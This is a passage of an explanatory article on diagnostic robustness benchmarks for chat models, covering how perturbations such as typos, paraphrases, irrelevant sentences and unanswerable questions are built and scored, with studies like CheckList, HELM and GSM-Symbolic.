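# Diagnostic robustness benchmarks for chat models: testing by input type and by task

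## What does a diagnostic robustness benchmark measure?

A diagnostic robustness benchmark tests chat models by changing questions in known ways and recording which changes make a model fail, and on which kinds of task. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer messages in a conversation; ChatGPT, for instance, runs on one. A language model continues the text it is given one piece at a time, drawing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, or items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks produce a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of items the model got right.

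A diagnostic robustness benchmark breaks down a model's results by task and by input type, because a single score cannot show where the errors occur. A model that does well on carefully edited exam questions may do worse when a hurried person types the same questions on a phone, and its performance may drop on some tasks but not others. The task is what the model has to do with the input, such as solving a sum, extracting the names from a letter or following formatting instructions. An input type is a class of inputs that share a feature of form, channel or context, such as misspelt text, a dialect, speech or a long conversation.

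To compare input types on equal terms, the tester usually starts with ordinary items and makes a second version of each by applying a controlled change, called a perturbation. The model's accuracy on the unchanged items is the baseline. The drop is the baseline minus the accuracy on the perturbed items, in percentage points. Because the model's wording is partly random, results will differ somewhat between two runs even if the perturbation has no effect. The size of that difference is the noise floor.

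Many perturbations are meant to preserve meaning, which requires that both the correct answer and the information needed to reach it stay the same. The second condition is easy to overlook. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached exhibit and requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The test question is whether the distributor must report a similar name that is not in the exhibit. Removing the definition doesn't change the correct answer, but it makes that answer impossible to work out from the text. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, got the question wrong without the definition and right with it. It would be a mistake to classify that error as sensitivity to small edits, because the model was missing information it needed.

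### Steady and wrong

Consistency is the share of items on which the model gives equivalent answers to all versions, whether those answers are right or wrong. Robustness is stricter, because the model must answer correctly and keep doing so when the input varies in ways that shouldn't matter.

A model can be more consistent than another and still be less accurate. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, put medical exam questions to five small models in five phrasings each: the original, a formal version, a plain one, one that told the model to answer as a physician, and one with almost no framing. Her consistency score for a question is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common answer, so the answers A, B, B, B, A score 0.6, though the stricter definition above would count that question as inconsistent. Gemma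 2, a Google model, had the highest consistency scores, averaging between 0.845 and 0.888 on the three question sets, and the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5%. On 77 of the 200 questions from the American licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Meta's Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.774 to 0.807, but much more accurate, at 49.0% to 65.0%.

These models had two to seven billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and the problem shrinks as models improve. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) covers models that judge other models' answers. It counts how often a judge gives the same verdict after the answers change position, and separately how often the verdict is also correct both times. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict 80.9% of the time but was right both times on only 61.0% of items. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures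 were 96.9% and 95.3%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern across groups of models answering paraphrased questions. Accuracy and consistency correlate negatively among smaller models (−0.51) and positively among larger ones (0.79).

A model that gets 95% of the original items right can be consistently wrong on at most 5% of them. However, a strong model may repeat its remaining errors, so a second try won't necessarily expose them. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions that depended on the special vocabulary of an invented workplace, without supplying the definitions, and it got 229 wrong at the first attempt. On 93 of those, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. The experiment never changed the input, so it tested whether errors persist under repetition rather than perturbation, but it does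 show that a repeated answer from a 2026 model is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

The terminology is not settled. *BrainBench* (2026) uses "consistency" for the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all ten runs. A model that gave the same wrong answer to a question ten times would score zero on it in *BrainBench*, but full marks under the definition used here.

### What the right behaviour is after a change

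A robust model should keep its answer the same under some changes to the input, but not all. For example, its answer to "A pen costs 2 euros. How much do 6 pens cost?" should stay the same if the question is reworded, but change if the price does.

- Misspell "pen" as "pne", and the answer should stay the same: 12 euros.
- Change 6 to 7, and the answer should change in a known way, to 14 euros.
- Delete the price, and the model should say that nobody can answer the question as it stands.

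A benchmark made only of misspellings would give full marks for consistency to a model that had memorised the answer "12 euros" and ignored the numbers in the question. To detect this fault, the benchmark also needs items where the edit changes the correct answer. The tester does not always need to know the new answer exactly. For example, adding "You are lame." to an airline complaint should not make a sentiment classifier rate the message as more positive, whatever its original rating.

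Work on robustness has given less attention to unanswerable questions, which models handle unevenly. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 grade-school maths problems into several thousand test items, 389 of which had no answer. When essential information was missing, the four models tested (o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini) recognised the difficulty in 92% to 95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of them did so in 7% to 8% of cases and phi4-mini in 47%; otherwise they did the arithmetic and returned a number. These rates deserve some caution because stronger models have since overtaken all four, and gpt-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also scored these items. Still, the spread is large enough to suggest that "unanswerable" covers several input types.

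### The table of tasks and input types

The basic result of a diagnostic benchmark is a table of tasks against input types, with one cell for each combination. The figures below are invented and give the accuracy of two models in per cent.

| Model and task | Unchanged text | Misspelt text | Irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, solving sums | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Model A, extracting names | 92 | 58 | 90 |
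| Model B, solving sums | 90 | 87 | 57 |
| Model B, extracting names | 92 | 88 | 90 |

Both models average 84% and have identical baselines, so an ordinary benchmark would show no difference between them. Yet Model A drops 34 points when it has to extract names from misspelt text, and Model B drops 33 when irrelevant text surrounds a sum. No other drop in the table exceeds 4 points. Model A's weakness is specific to that combination of task and input type, since it solves misspelt sums almost as well as clean ones.

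The better choice of model depends on the deployment distribution, which is the set of inputs and tasks a model receives in actual use and how often each occurs. For example, Model B is the better choice for a firm that extracts customers' names from hastily typed complaints, but a homework service whose pupils paste in whole pages around each problem should use Model A.

Real models show contrasts of this kind, at least across input types on a single task. Golsefid's single-task study reports, for each input type, an accuracy score that gives more weight to the more heavily altered items. On that measure, gpt-4o-mini fell from a baseline of 0.89 to 0.68 with irrelevant sentences in the problem and 0.65 with extra padding, but only to 0.85 on noisy, misspelt text. The smaller phi4-mini started at 0.72 and scored 0.73 with irrelevant sentences and 0.78 with padding, but fell to 0.47 on the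 noisy text.

### CheckList and HELM

The grid is older than chat models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does with given inputs without reading its code. Its method, CheckList, is a table whose columns are three types of test and whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the handling of names and robustness to typos. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet whose mood is being rated. A directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the output a certain way, such as adding an insult.

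Ribeiro and colleagues applied the grid to programs that rated sentiment, spotted duplicate questions and answered questions about a passage. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment benchmark. But on sentences whose negation comes at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The benchmark did not reveal BERT's weakness, because BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark's sentences that contained a negation. In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners, those who had the list of capabilities and a tool for generating examples each found about six bugs they judged worth fixing, while those who worked unaided each found about two.

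Invariance tests only compare a model's output before and after the tester changes the input, so they need no answer key and are easy to run on unlabelled text. For the same reason, a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes. The minimum functionality tests, which do have answer keys, stop a consistently wrong model from passing the whole grid.

HELM brought robustness into the general comparison of large language models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, ran 30 models on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language, and reported up to seven measures for each, robustness beside accuracy among them. Of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and measure they filled 98. Their robustness score takes the worst result over the altered versions of each item and then averages over items. If s(i, j) is the score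 on version j of item i, and there are n items, then

R = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ s(i, j).

An item counts in full only if the model gets every version right. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but scored 38.9% under perturbation. A worst-case score falls as the number of versions grows, so this difference is not a drop in the sense defined earlier. For example, a model that independently got each of five versions right 90% of the time would have a worst-case score of 59%, even though its accuracy on each version was still 90%.

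Liang and colleagues limited the changes that should not affect the answer to mild, natural ones, such as common misspellings and altered capitalization. They also tested changes that should alter the answer, but only on two datasets, because people have to write such items by hand and only a few sets existed.

### Ways of sorting the inputs

Surface form covers misspellings, capitals, spacing, punctuation and layout, which change how the words look but not which words are used. Wording and dialect cover the same request in other words, whether a paraphrase, a plainer register or a regional variety of the language. Sorting changes into these categories takes judgement. Golsefid puts paraphrase under surface form, together with misspelling and layout. Liang and colleagues count dialect under fairness rather than robustness, although they test it in the same way, by substituting terms in existing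 items to turn Standard American English into African American English. They note that this procedure starts from one group's text and so misses any difference between the groups' writing that goes beyond the substituted terms.

In tests of surrounding context, the tester leaves the question unchanged and adds material around it. This may be a few plausible but irrelevant sentences, which a model might wrongly use in its solution, or a lot of harmless detail that makes the question harder to find. Golsefid's figures for gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini suggest that handling such material is a different skill from handling bad spelling.

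Conflicting instructions are directions that contradict the task, such as a remark in the text that suggests the wrong operation. This category is the closest to a deliberate attack. Golsefid grades most kinds of change over five severity levels, which for conflicts run from a mild "perhaps" or "consider" to a fake command from an administrator. All four models fell below 80% of their own baseline at some level, which Golsefid treats as a shared weakness. The two strongest, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, did so only at the top level. The result for gpt-4o-mini matters more for ordinary use, because it fell below 80% at the second level, a hint at the wrong operation, which a confused customer might well give.

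Answerability distinguishes questions that have an answer from those that don't, either because a fact is missing or because a premise is false. The two kinds of question can be hard to tell apart. In the contract example, nothing in the reporting clause shows that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning, so a passage can look complete to any reader and still not settle the question.

Channel is the route by which the input arrives: typed text, speech, a photograph of a page, or a series of turns in a conversation. It overlaps with the other categories. A transcript of speech, for example, may also contain misheard words, repetitions and traces of a regional accent, any of which could cause a failure on speech. The name of an input type refers to a single change if the benchmark makes one controlled change, but it may cover several differences at once if the benchmark uses inputs as people produced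 them.

### Ways of sorting the tasks

Tasks differ in what counts as a correct answer, and this determines which perturbations a tester can use. In classification, the model picks one label from a fixed list, and the tester compares it with the correct label. In extraction, the model has to return a piece of the input, so even a typo can make the correct answer unclear. If the typo is in the name that the model should extract, the right answer could be either the corrupted name or the original. Reasoning tasks, at least in school mathematics, end in a number that a program can check. Golsefid accepts any result within 0.1% of the answer key.

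Instruction following concerns the form of an answer as well as its content, and tests of other tasks can depend on it. Hariprasad's medical questions called for a single letter or word. Meditron-7B, a model with extra medical training but none in following instructions, failed to give a valid answer to 99.0% of the questions in one set. It may have known some of the medicine, but the score can't show this because each question also tested whether the model could answer in the required form. Open-ended writing is the hardest task to fit into the table. Liang and colleagues left it out of their robustness scores because they saw no uniform way to say how the ideal text should change when the prompt does.

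Much of the early work tested one task at a time. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) sorted the robustness studies of its day by task: translation, question answering, text classification, code, mathematics, dialogue and inference. Of the eleven studies it lists under those headings, nine appear under only one. Each team also used its own perturbations, so nobody could compare results across tasks to see whether a given change harmed translation more than mathematics.

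### Sixty-eight perturbations

*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue from IBM Research, sorts 68 perturbations into 11 families. One family is a control that returns the text unchanged. The others include edits to words, characters, layout and padding; paraphrases; emotional appeals placed before the question; and reordered specifications for structured data. Tran flags eight perturbations, including instructions that a human reader cannot see, as out of scope for robustness testing. Tran also suggests why each family might matter. For example, a language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and a misspelt or oddly spaced word splits into different and often rarer tokens than the familiar form. This is a plausible account of how a harmless-looking edit affects the model, but Tran does not claim to have shown which property of an edit is responsible.

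The catalogue shows why results from different studies are hard to compare. Even "typo" has had several meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring characters, while Liang and colleagues used common misspellings. Golsefid's noisy inputs mix misspellings with corrupted characters and whole words at increasing density. Tran's catalogue has one entry for random character errors, another that imitates keyboard slips and phonetic spelling, and a third in which a language model rewrites the text with the errors a person might make. It also has separate entries for dropped apostrophes, stretched letters and merged words. If one team reports a two-point drop under typos and another reports a ten-point drop, the models may be equally robust but tested with different edits.

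Tran's remedy is a shared library in which the same name, settings and random seed always produce the same edit, except for the 16 entries that rely on a language model for the rewriting. The library can also call ten perturbations from the released code of *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework that applies meaning-preserving changes to existing benchmarks. Two teams that use the library can at least be sure they made the same change, but they still have to agree on the items, the prompt and the severity.

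Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that the average can hide changes even within one cell. Swapping confusable words ("off" for "of", "there" for "their") lowered accuracy by only 0.85 points on average over 1,172 science questions. Yet around fifty answers changed for each model, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy hides most of these changes because they offset each other. The share of items whose correctness changes in either direction is called the flip rate.

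An edit can have a precise name and still change a text's meaning. Tran used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare texts before and after each edit. It rated the meaning as unchanged in every pair for edits to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation marks, and in 74% of pairs for edits to words. The comparison used only six source texts, too few to rate individual perturbations. But the word edits include substituting a wrong but valid word and removing small connecting words, and some of these will change the question. A model that then gives a different answer may have answered the changed question correctly.

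## How is a test built so that only one thing changes?

A wrong answer to a changed question is informative only if the tester knows what changed. If a misspelt question is also longer or harder than the original, or no longer has the same answer, any of those differences could have caused the error. Building a diagnostic benchmark therefore largely means ruling out unintended differences.

### Making a matched pair

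The tester first chooses seed items, the original questions that all the perturbed versions are made from. A good seed contains everything needed to answer it and has one answer that a program can check. The models should also get most of the seeds right, because if a model already fails a question, adding spelling errors can't lower its score on that question any further.

The tester next makes a minimal edit, which changes one feature and leaves the rest of the text alone, and then has to confirm that the feature changed. A language model asked for a thorough rewording may return almost the same sentence, and a correct answer to that sentence is no evidence that the tested model can handle rewording.

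The tester also checks that the edit hasn't changed the correct answer and that a careful reader could still work it out. Deleting the definition of "Trademarks" in the contract example would leave the correct answer the same, but the reader could no longer work it out.

Finally, the tester pairs each original with its changed version and gives both to the model with the same instructions, settings and scoring rule. If a changed version fails a check, the tester should drop its original too, so that both averages cover the same questions. The tester should also check the scoring rule, most simply by running it on the official solutions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that a bug made a widely used testing package score the official solutions to a set of competition maths problems at only about 70%.

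The table below takes one invented word problem through five perturbations.

| Version | Text | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker packs 6 boxes with 8 rolls in each. She sells 30 of the rolls. How many are left? | 18 |
| Typos | A bakr packs 6 boxs with 8 rolls in each. She sels 30 of teh rolls. How many are left? | 18 |
| Paraphrase | Each of a baker's 6 boxes holds 8 rolls. If customers buy 30 of the rolls, how many remain? | 18 |
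| Irrelevant sentence | The original, with "The café next door sold 12 cakes that morning" before the question. | 18 |
| Conflicting instruction | The original, followed by "Perhaps you should add the 30 instead." | 18 |
| Impossible premise | The original, but she sells 60 of the rolls. | She can't sell 60 rolls, because she has only 48. |

The typos do not change any numbers. If one had turned "30" into "3", the text would still look like the same question with a typo, but the correct answer would be 45. The irrelevant sentence is about another shop and other goods, so it gives no reason to change the calculation. "Five of the rolls are burnt" would work less well, because a reader might reasonably assume that the baker throws those rolls away, and answer 13.

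The right response to a conflicting instruction depends on how firm the instruction is. "Perhaps" doesn't change the original question, so a model that answers 78 has followed a bad suggestion. But if the user writes "Ignore the sale", a model that answers 48 has arguably done as it was told.

The impossible version changes one digit of the original, turning 30 into 60. Changing 30 to 36 is an equally small edit, but it produces an ordinary question with a new answer, 12. A model that answers −12 to the impossible version has subtracted correctly but still fails the test, because the question has no valid answer.

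### Golsefid's graded tests

Golsefid's preprint of August 2026 applies this procedure on a larger scale and at five severity levels. The seeds are 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems released in 2021. A language model wrote candidate versions of each seed in seven families. Six families keep the answer the same: paraphrase, noisy text, layout, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh, Knowledge Boundary, makes the question unanswerable.

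Every candidate had to pass automatic checks. One confirmed that the numbers needed for the answer were still there. For paraphrases, noisy text, irrelevant sentences and padding, a language model checked whether the original problem still followed from the new text. Layout edits skipped that check because they keep every word in place. A model acting as a judge also checked that rewordings kept the meaning, that added material was inessential, and that unanswerable questions had no answer. For conflicting instructions, this judge was the only check on meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. About one in five failed, which suggests that a benchmark of unchecked model-written items might contain a similar share of faulty ones.

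Golsefid assigns severity by measuring the finished text, so a candidate that the generator wrote for level 3 counts as level 2 if it measures as level 2. For most families the measure is the share of the text that changed,

score = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. For example, adding a 50-character sentence to a 100-character problem gives M = 100 and T = 250, and so a score of 0.2. Each family has its own bands for turning scores into levels. The measure is reproducible, but it counts characters and takes no account of difficulty, so a long and obviously irrelevant sentence scores higher than a short misleading one. For conflicting instructions, the level depends instead on how explicit the conflict is, from the mild suggestions to the fake administrator commands described earlier.

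The Collapse Point is the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline:

CP = min{k : acc(Lₖ) < 0.80 × acc(L₀)}.

Here acc(Lₖ) is accuracy at level k, and acc(L₀) is the baseline, averaged over three runs of each seed. o4-mini has a baseline of 98.0% and collapses when its accuracy falls below 78.4%. The small phi4-mini has a baseline of 72.3% and collapses below 57.8%. The table gives the number of tests in each family and the level at which each model collapsed, if it did.

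| Family | Tests | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 573 | none | none | none | none |
| Noisy text | 751 | none | none | none | 2 |
| Layout | 818 | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | 605 | none | none | 1 | none |
| Padding | 737 | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 600 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge Boundary | 389 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

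The two strongest models did not collapse at any of the five levels of paraphrase, noise, layout, irrelevant sentences or padding. Of the two weaker models, gpt-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, and phi4-mini collapsed at the second level of noise. Because the threshold for collapse depends on a model's baseline, a result of "none" does not mean that the model did well. For example, phi4-mini could get four questions in ten wrong without collapsing.

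The five levels in the Knowledge Boundary row are categories of unanswerable question, not increasing degrees of perturbation: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise. Listing them in another order would change the Collapse Points, so the recognition rates are more useful. For the three categories whose rates were not given earlier, the four models recognised fabricated evidence in 78% to 90% of cases, unknowable values in 36% to 74% and invented entities in 33% to 67%. Golsefid also plots accuracy over all families together, and every model's accuracy falls steeply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini and between 41% and 46% for the others. Golsefid attributes this mainly to the impossible premises, which are all at that level, so the curve is poor evidence that heavier perturbation in general causes a sudden failure.

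Knowledge Boundary also changes more than one thing. Its prompt for flawed questions instructed the models to explain the problem, rather than invent an answer, if a question had a false premise or lacked information. The prompt for ordinary questions contained no such instruction. The low scores on impossible premises are more striking because the models had this instruction, but the recognition rates can't show how often a model would object without it.

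The pairing is also incomplete. One test for each of the 100 seeds at each of five levels would make 500 tests, but Knowledge Boundary has 389, so some seeds are missing from some levels. The threshold still comes from the baseline on all 100 seeds. Golsefid worked alone, used one kind of task, and relied on models for most of the checks on meaning. The preprint itself recommends validating a sample against human judgements. In FLUKE, a benchmark that makes the same kinds of edit on several tasks, people check the edits that a language model writes.

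### Changes the tester didn't intend

Adding an irrelevant sentence also makes the question longer, so a model may do worse because of the length rather than the distraction. A third version can separate the two effects by adding filler of the same length that contains nothing a model could mistake for data. Golsefid's padding family comes close to this. gpt-4o-mini collapsed under padding too, so length may account for some of its trouble with irrelevant sentences. It collapsed at an earlier level with irrelevant sentences than with padding, but this doesn't settle whether length or distraction was responsible, because level 1 adds a different amount of text in each family.

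A language model that paraphrases a question can also tidy it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each benchmark question, with instructions to preserve the meaning and complete sentence fragments naturally. Questions that began as fragments were therefore both reworded and completed. If completing a question makes it easier, the test will understate how much rewording hurts performance. GPT-4o mini also refused to paraphrase 31 of the 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language. That is too few to affect an average, but a benchmark on medicine or crime could lose a larger share of its questions this way, and they would not be a random selection.

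A paraphrase also carries the style of the model that wrote it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests a scoring method that gives each answer option the score of its best-scoring paraphrase, to remove advantages that come only from wording. The researchers first used paraphrases written by Claude, then repeated the test with paraphrases from Google and OpenAI models. The method narrowed the gaps in scores with all three models' paraphrases, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. The effect therefore did not depend on Claude's style.

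The problem is worse when the same model writes the test and takes it. Its own phrasing may be unusually easy for it to answer, and it can't be relied on to catch ambiguities in what it writes. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) addresses this by having two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer questions paraphrased by each other. Accuracy on ARC fell by 6 to 10 points whichever model answered. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from one model's peculiarities, though both models could still have made some questions harder when paraphrasing them.

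### Seed items the model has already seen

If test questions were in a model's training data, the model may recall their answers instead of working them out. This is called contamination, and it distorts a robustness test by raising the baseline. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 seeds and has memorised the answers to another five. Its baseline is 85%, and any edit that stops it recognising those five will lower its score by 5 points, even if the edit makes no question harder.

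*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* shows that such a gain can disappear completely. The researchers trained a series of models from scratch, with different amounts of a 5,000-problem competition maths test in the training data. The contaminated models scored higher on the original problems. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, the whole gain vanished at every level of contamination and model size. The models were small because each condition required training a separate one, so the result may not apply to larger models, which could recognise a problem despite more rewording.

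Testers who can't inspect the training data can look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers. A model that has memorised a question should do well on the original and worse on several paraphrases of it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) looks for questions with this gap, finds few, and infers that there was little contamination.

Getting the original question right and a paraphrase wrong is not conclusive evidence of contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases where a model failed the original and got a paraphrase right, which memorising the original can't explain. Some of the apparent signs of contamination may instead be sensitivity to wording, which changes answers in both directions. A tester should therefore check whether more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Even that difference could mean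 that the paraphrases are harder.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) were concerned about contamination, so in *GSM-Symbolic* they generated new questions from old ones. They turned the 100 GSM8K problems that Golsefid later used into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They then generated 50 new problems from each template, 5,000 in all, which had different answers but required the same steps to solve. The researchers checked that the original values gave the original answer, read ten samples from each template, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

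Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new problems. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, although GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

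ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that most of these declines were too small to distinguish from chance, because each baseline came from only 100 questions. When each model was analyzed separately, three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Across all the models, there was some weak evidence of a decline. The four individual results are also doubtful, because two of them concern Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives each of these models exactly the same score on the new problems as its instruction-trained version, despite different scores on the originals, which looks like a copying error.

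In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the declines are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions, arguing that a system that really understood a problem would solve every renamed copy of it, so any variation is evidence of a lack of understanding. This standard is reasonable for renamed copies but harder to apply to new numbers, because a person who understands a problem can still make an arithmetic mistake.

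The numbers had become larger. In the published example of a template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition to estimate how often it would get all three calculations in that problem right. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's total decline of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

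Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and ran 20 of the open models again. Eight showed a significant change. The researchers then gave each question a score for the size of its numbers, the sum of their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n.

The baker problem scores about 3.2 with the numbers 6, 8 and 30. With 16, 28 and 130, it would need the same steps but score about 4.8. When the analysis adjusted for this score, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In phi-2, one of the other four, the change disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models whose declines Długosz and colleagues could not explain without patterns learned in training. They tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results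 bear on the 2024 claim but don't show how newer models would do.

The statistical objections don't apply to the largest effect in *GSM-Symbolic*. In another set of problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these problems, against 94.9% on the versions without the clause, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. The ICLR Blogposts analysis confirmed that every model did significantly worse with the added clause.

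It is still disputed whether the added clauses were really irrelevant. As with the burnt rolls, a reader may assume that the small kiwis matter because the question mentions them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an informal replication, tests whether this explains the drop in accuracy. The original clauses are not public, so the replication used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, which gave 945 usable questions. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a drop much like the one in the 2024 paper. GPT-5.5 then audited the clauses and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. It kept a remark that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, and rejected one that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season. On the 117 questions with irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

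Since GPT-4o recovered along with the newer models, the result reflects the quality of the clauses more than any progress since 2024. The audit is open to question because its two auditors agreed poorly. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus kept 36%, although the drops were close to zero under either. Because a model decided which clauses were clear enough to keep, it may also have thrown out some that would confuse models but not a careful person. The original set contained at least one such clause, in a problem that gave the current prices of some school supplies and asked what Liam should pay now. The problem mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices.

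Golsefid's results on the same 100 seeds suggest that sensitivity to irrelevant sentences varies between models. When these sentences were added, o4-mini's score on the weighted accuracy measure described earlier fell from 0.980 to 0.966, while gemini-2.5-flash's rose from 0.943 to 0.947. The added sentences had passed a check for irrelevance, so ambiguity is less likely to explain gpt-4o-mini's much larger drop on the same items.

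## Which measures reveal a failure, and how much of it is chance?

Whether a model looks robust can depend on which measure a tester applies to its answers to matched pairs of questions. The tester also has to work out how much of the apparent change exceeds what chance alone would produce.

### Counting lost and gained answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in their original form and again with typos, with these results:

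| Original | With typos | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 5 |

Let n be the number of pairs, b the number of items the model lost (right before the edit and wrong after it) and c the number it gained. Then

drop = 100 × (b − c)/n

flip rate = 100 × (b + c)/n.

Here b and c are both 8, so the drop is 0 points and the flip rate is 16%. Accuracy is 80% with or without typos. A company that cares only about its total number of errors could reasonably ignore the typos, but eight customers who would have had a correct answer now get a wrong one.

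The flip rate doesn't show whether the changes were losses or gains, so it is best to report b and c. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers under one kind of edit, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. The flip rate also depends on what counts as a flip. That study counts every changed answer, including a switch from one wrong answer to another. By that rule, the flip rate in the table above would be 21%.

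With several versions of each item, the tester can use two stricter measures. Consistency is

C = (number of items with equivalent answers to all versions)/n.

Worst-version accuracy, W, is the share of items that the model gets right in every version, as in HELM's robustness score. In the example, W is 72% and C is 79%, because the seven repeated wrong answers count as consistent.

Like worst-version accuracy, consistency can only stay level or fall as the tester adds versions, so results based on different numbers of versions aren't comparable. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to tell real portraits from generated ones, with a different set of worked examples in the prompt on each pass. Averaged over all the models, the answer changed at least once in six passes for 25.7% of portraits. In four models that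 the study examined more closely, the answers on the first pass differed from those on a single later pass for only 7% to 14% of portraits.

### Instability and worst-tail degradation

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, introduce two measures that still register changes when gains and losses cancel out. They ask each question many times to estimate how often the model gets it right. Let s(i, 0) be the model's success rate on question i alone, and s(i, j) its rate when irrelevant text j comes before the question. Averaged over M texts, the change for that question is

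Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ s(i, j) − s(i, 0).

Instability is the average size of this change, whatever its direction:

INS = (1/n) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions that the added text harmed most. If Δ₍₁₎ is the most negative change, Δ₍₂₎ the next, and m is a tenth of n, rounded up, then

WTD = −(1/m) (Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎).

With one edit and one answer to each version, every Δᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, and instability equals the flip rate. The typo example would have an instability of 16%. Its worst-tail degradation would be 80%, because the worst ten items are the eight lost ones and two that didn't change. With repeated answers, Δᵢ can also take values in between, so a question whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% adds 0.3 to the sum. However, the formula averages over the texts before taking the absolute value. If one text helps with a question and another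 hurts, the two effects cancel, and instability can understate how much a model's answers depend on the particular text.

### Nonsense before the question

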